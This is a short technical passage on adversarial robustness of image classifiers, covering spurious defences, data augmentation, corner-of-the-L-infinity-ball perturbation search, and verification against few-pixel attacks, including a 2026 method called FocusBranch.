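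Most of the defences that strong attacks had already broken did not make successful perturbations rarer, so their apparent robustness was spurious. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of ordinary images, made successful perturbations rarer but did not improve accuracy under attack. The method searches only the corners of the L-infinity ball, where every pixel changes by the full budget, because PGD nearly always uses its whole budget. It therefore can't show whether sparse perturbations, which change only a few pixels, are common.

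Even a strong attack can fail to find a perturbation that exists, so verification tries to prove that there is none. Some earlier methods do this for few-pixel attacks by classifying many copies of the image, each with random parts removed, and taking a majority vote. A few changed pixels can then affect only some of the votes. *FocusBranch* (2026) instead tries to verify ordinary networks, which don't use such a vote, and describes this as a hard problem.
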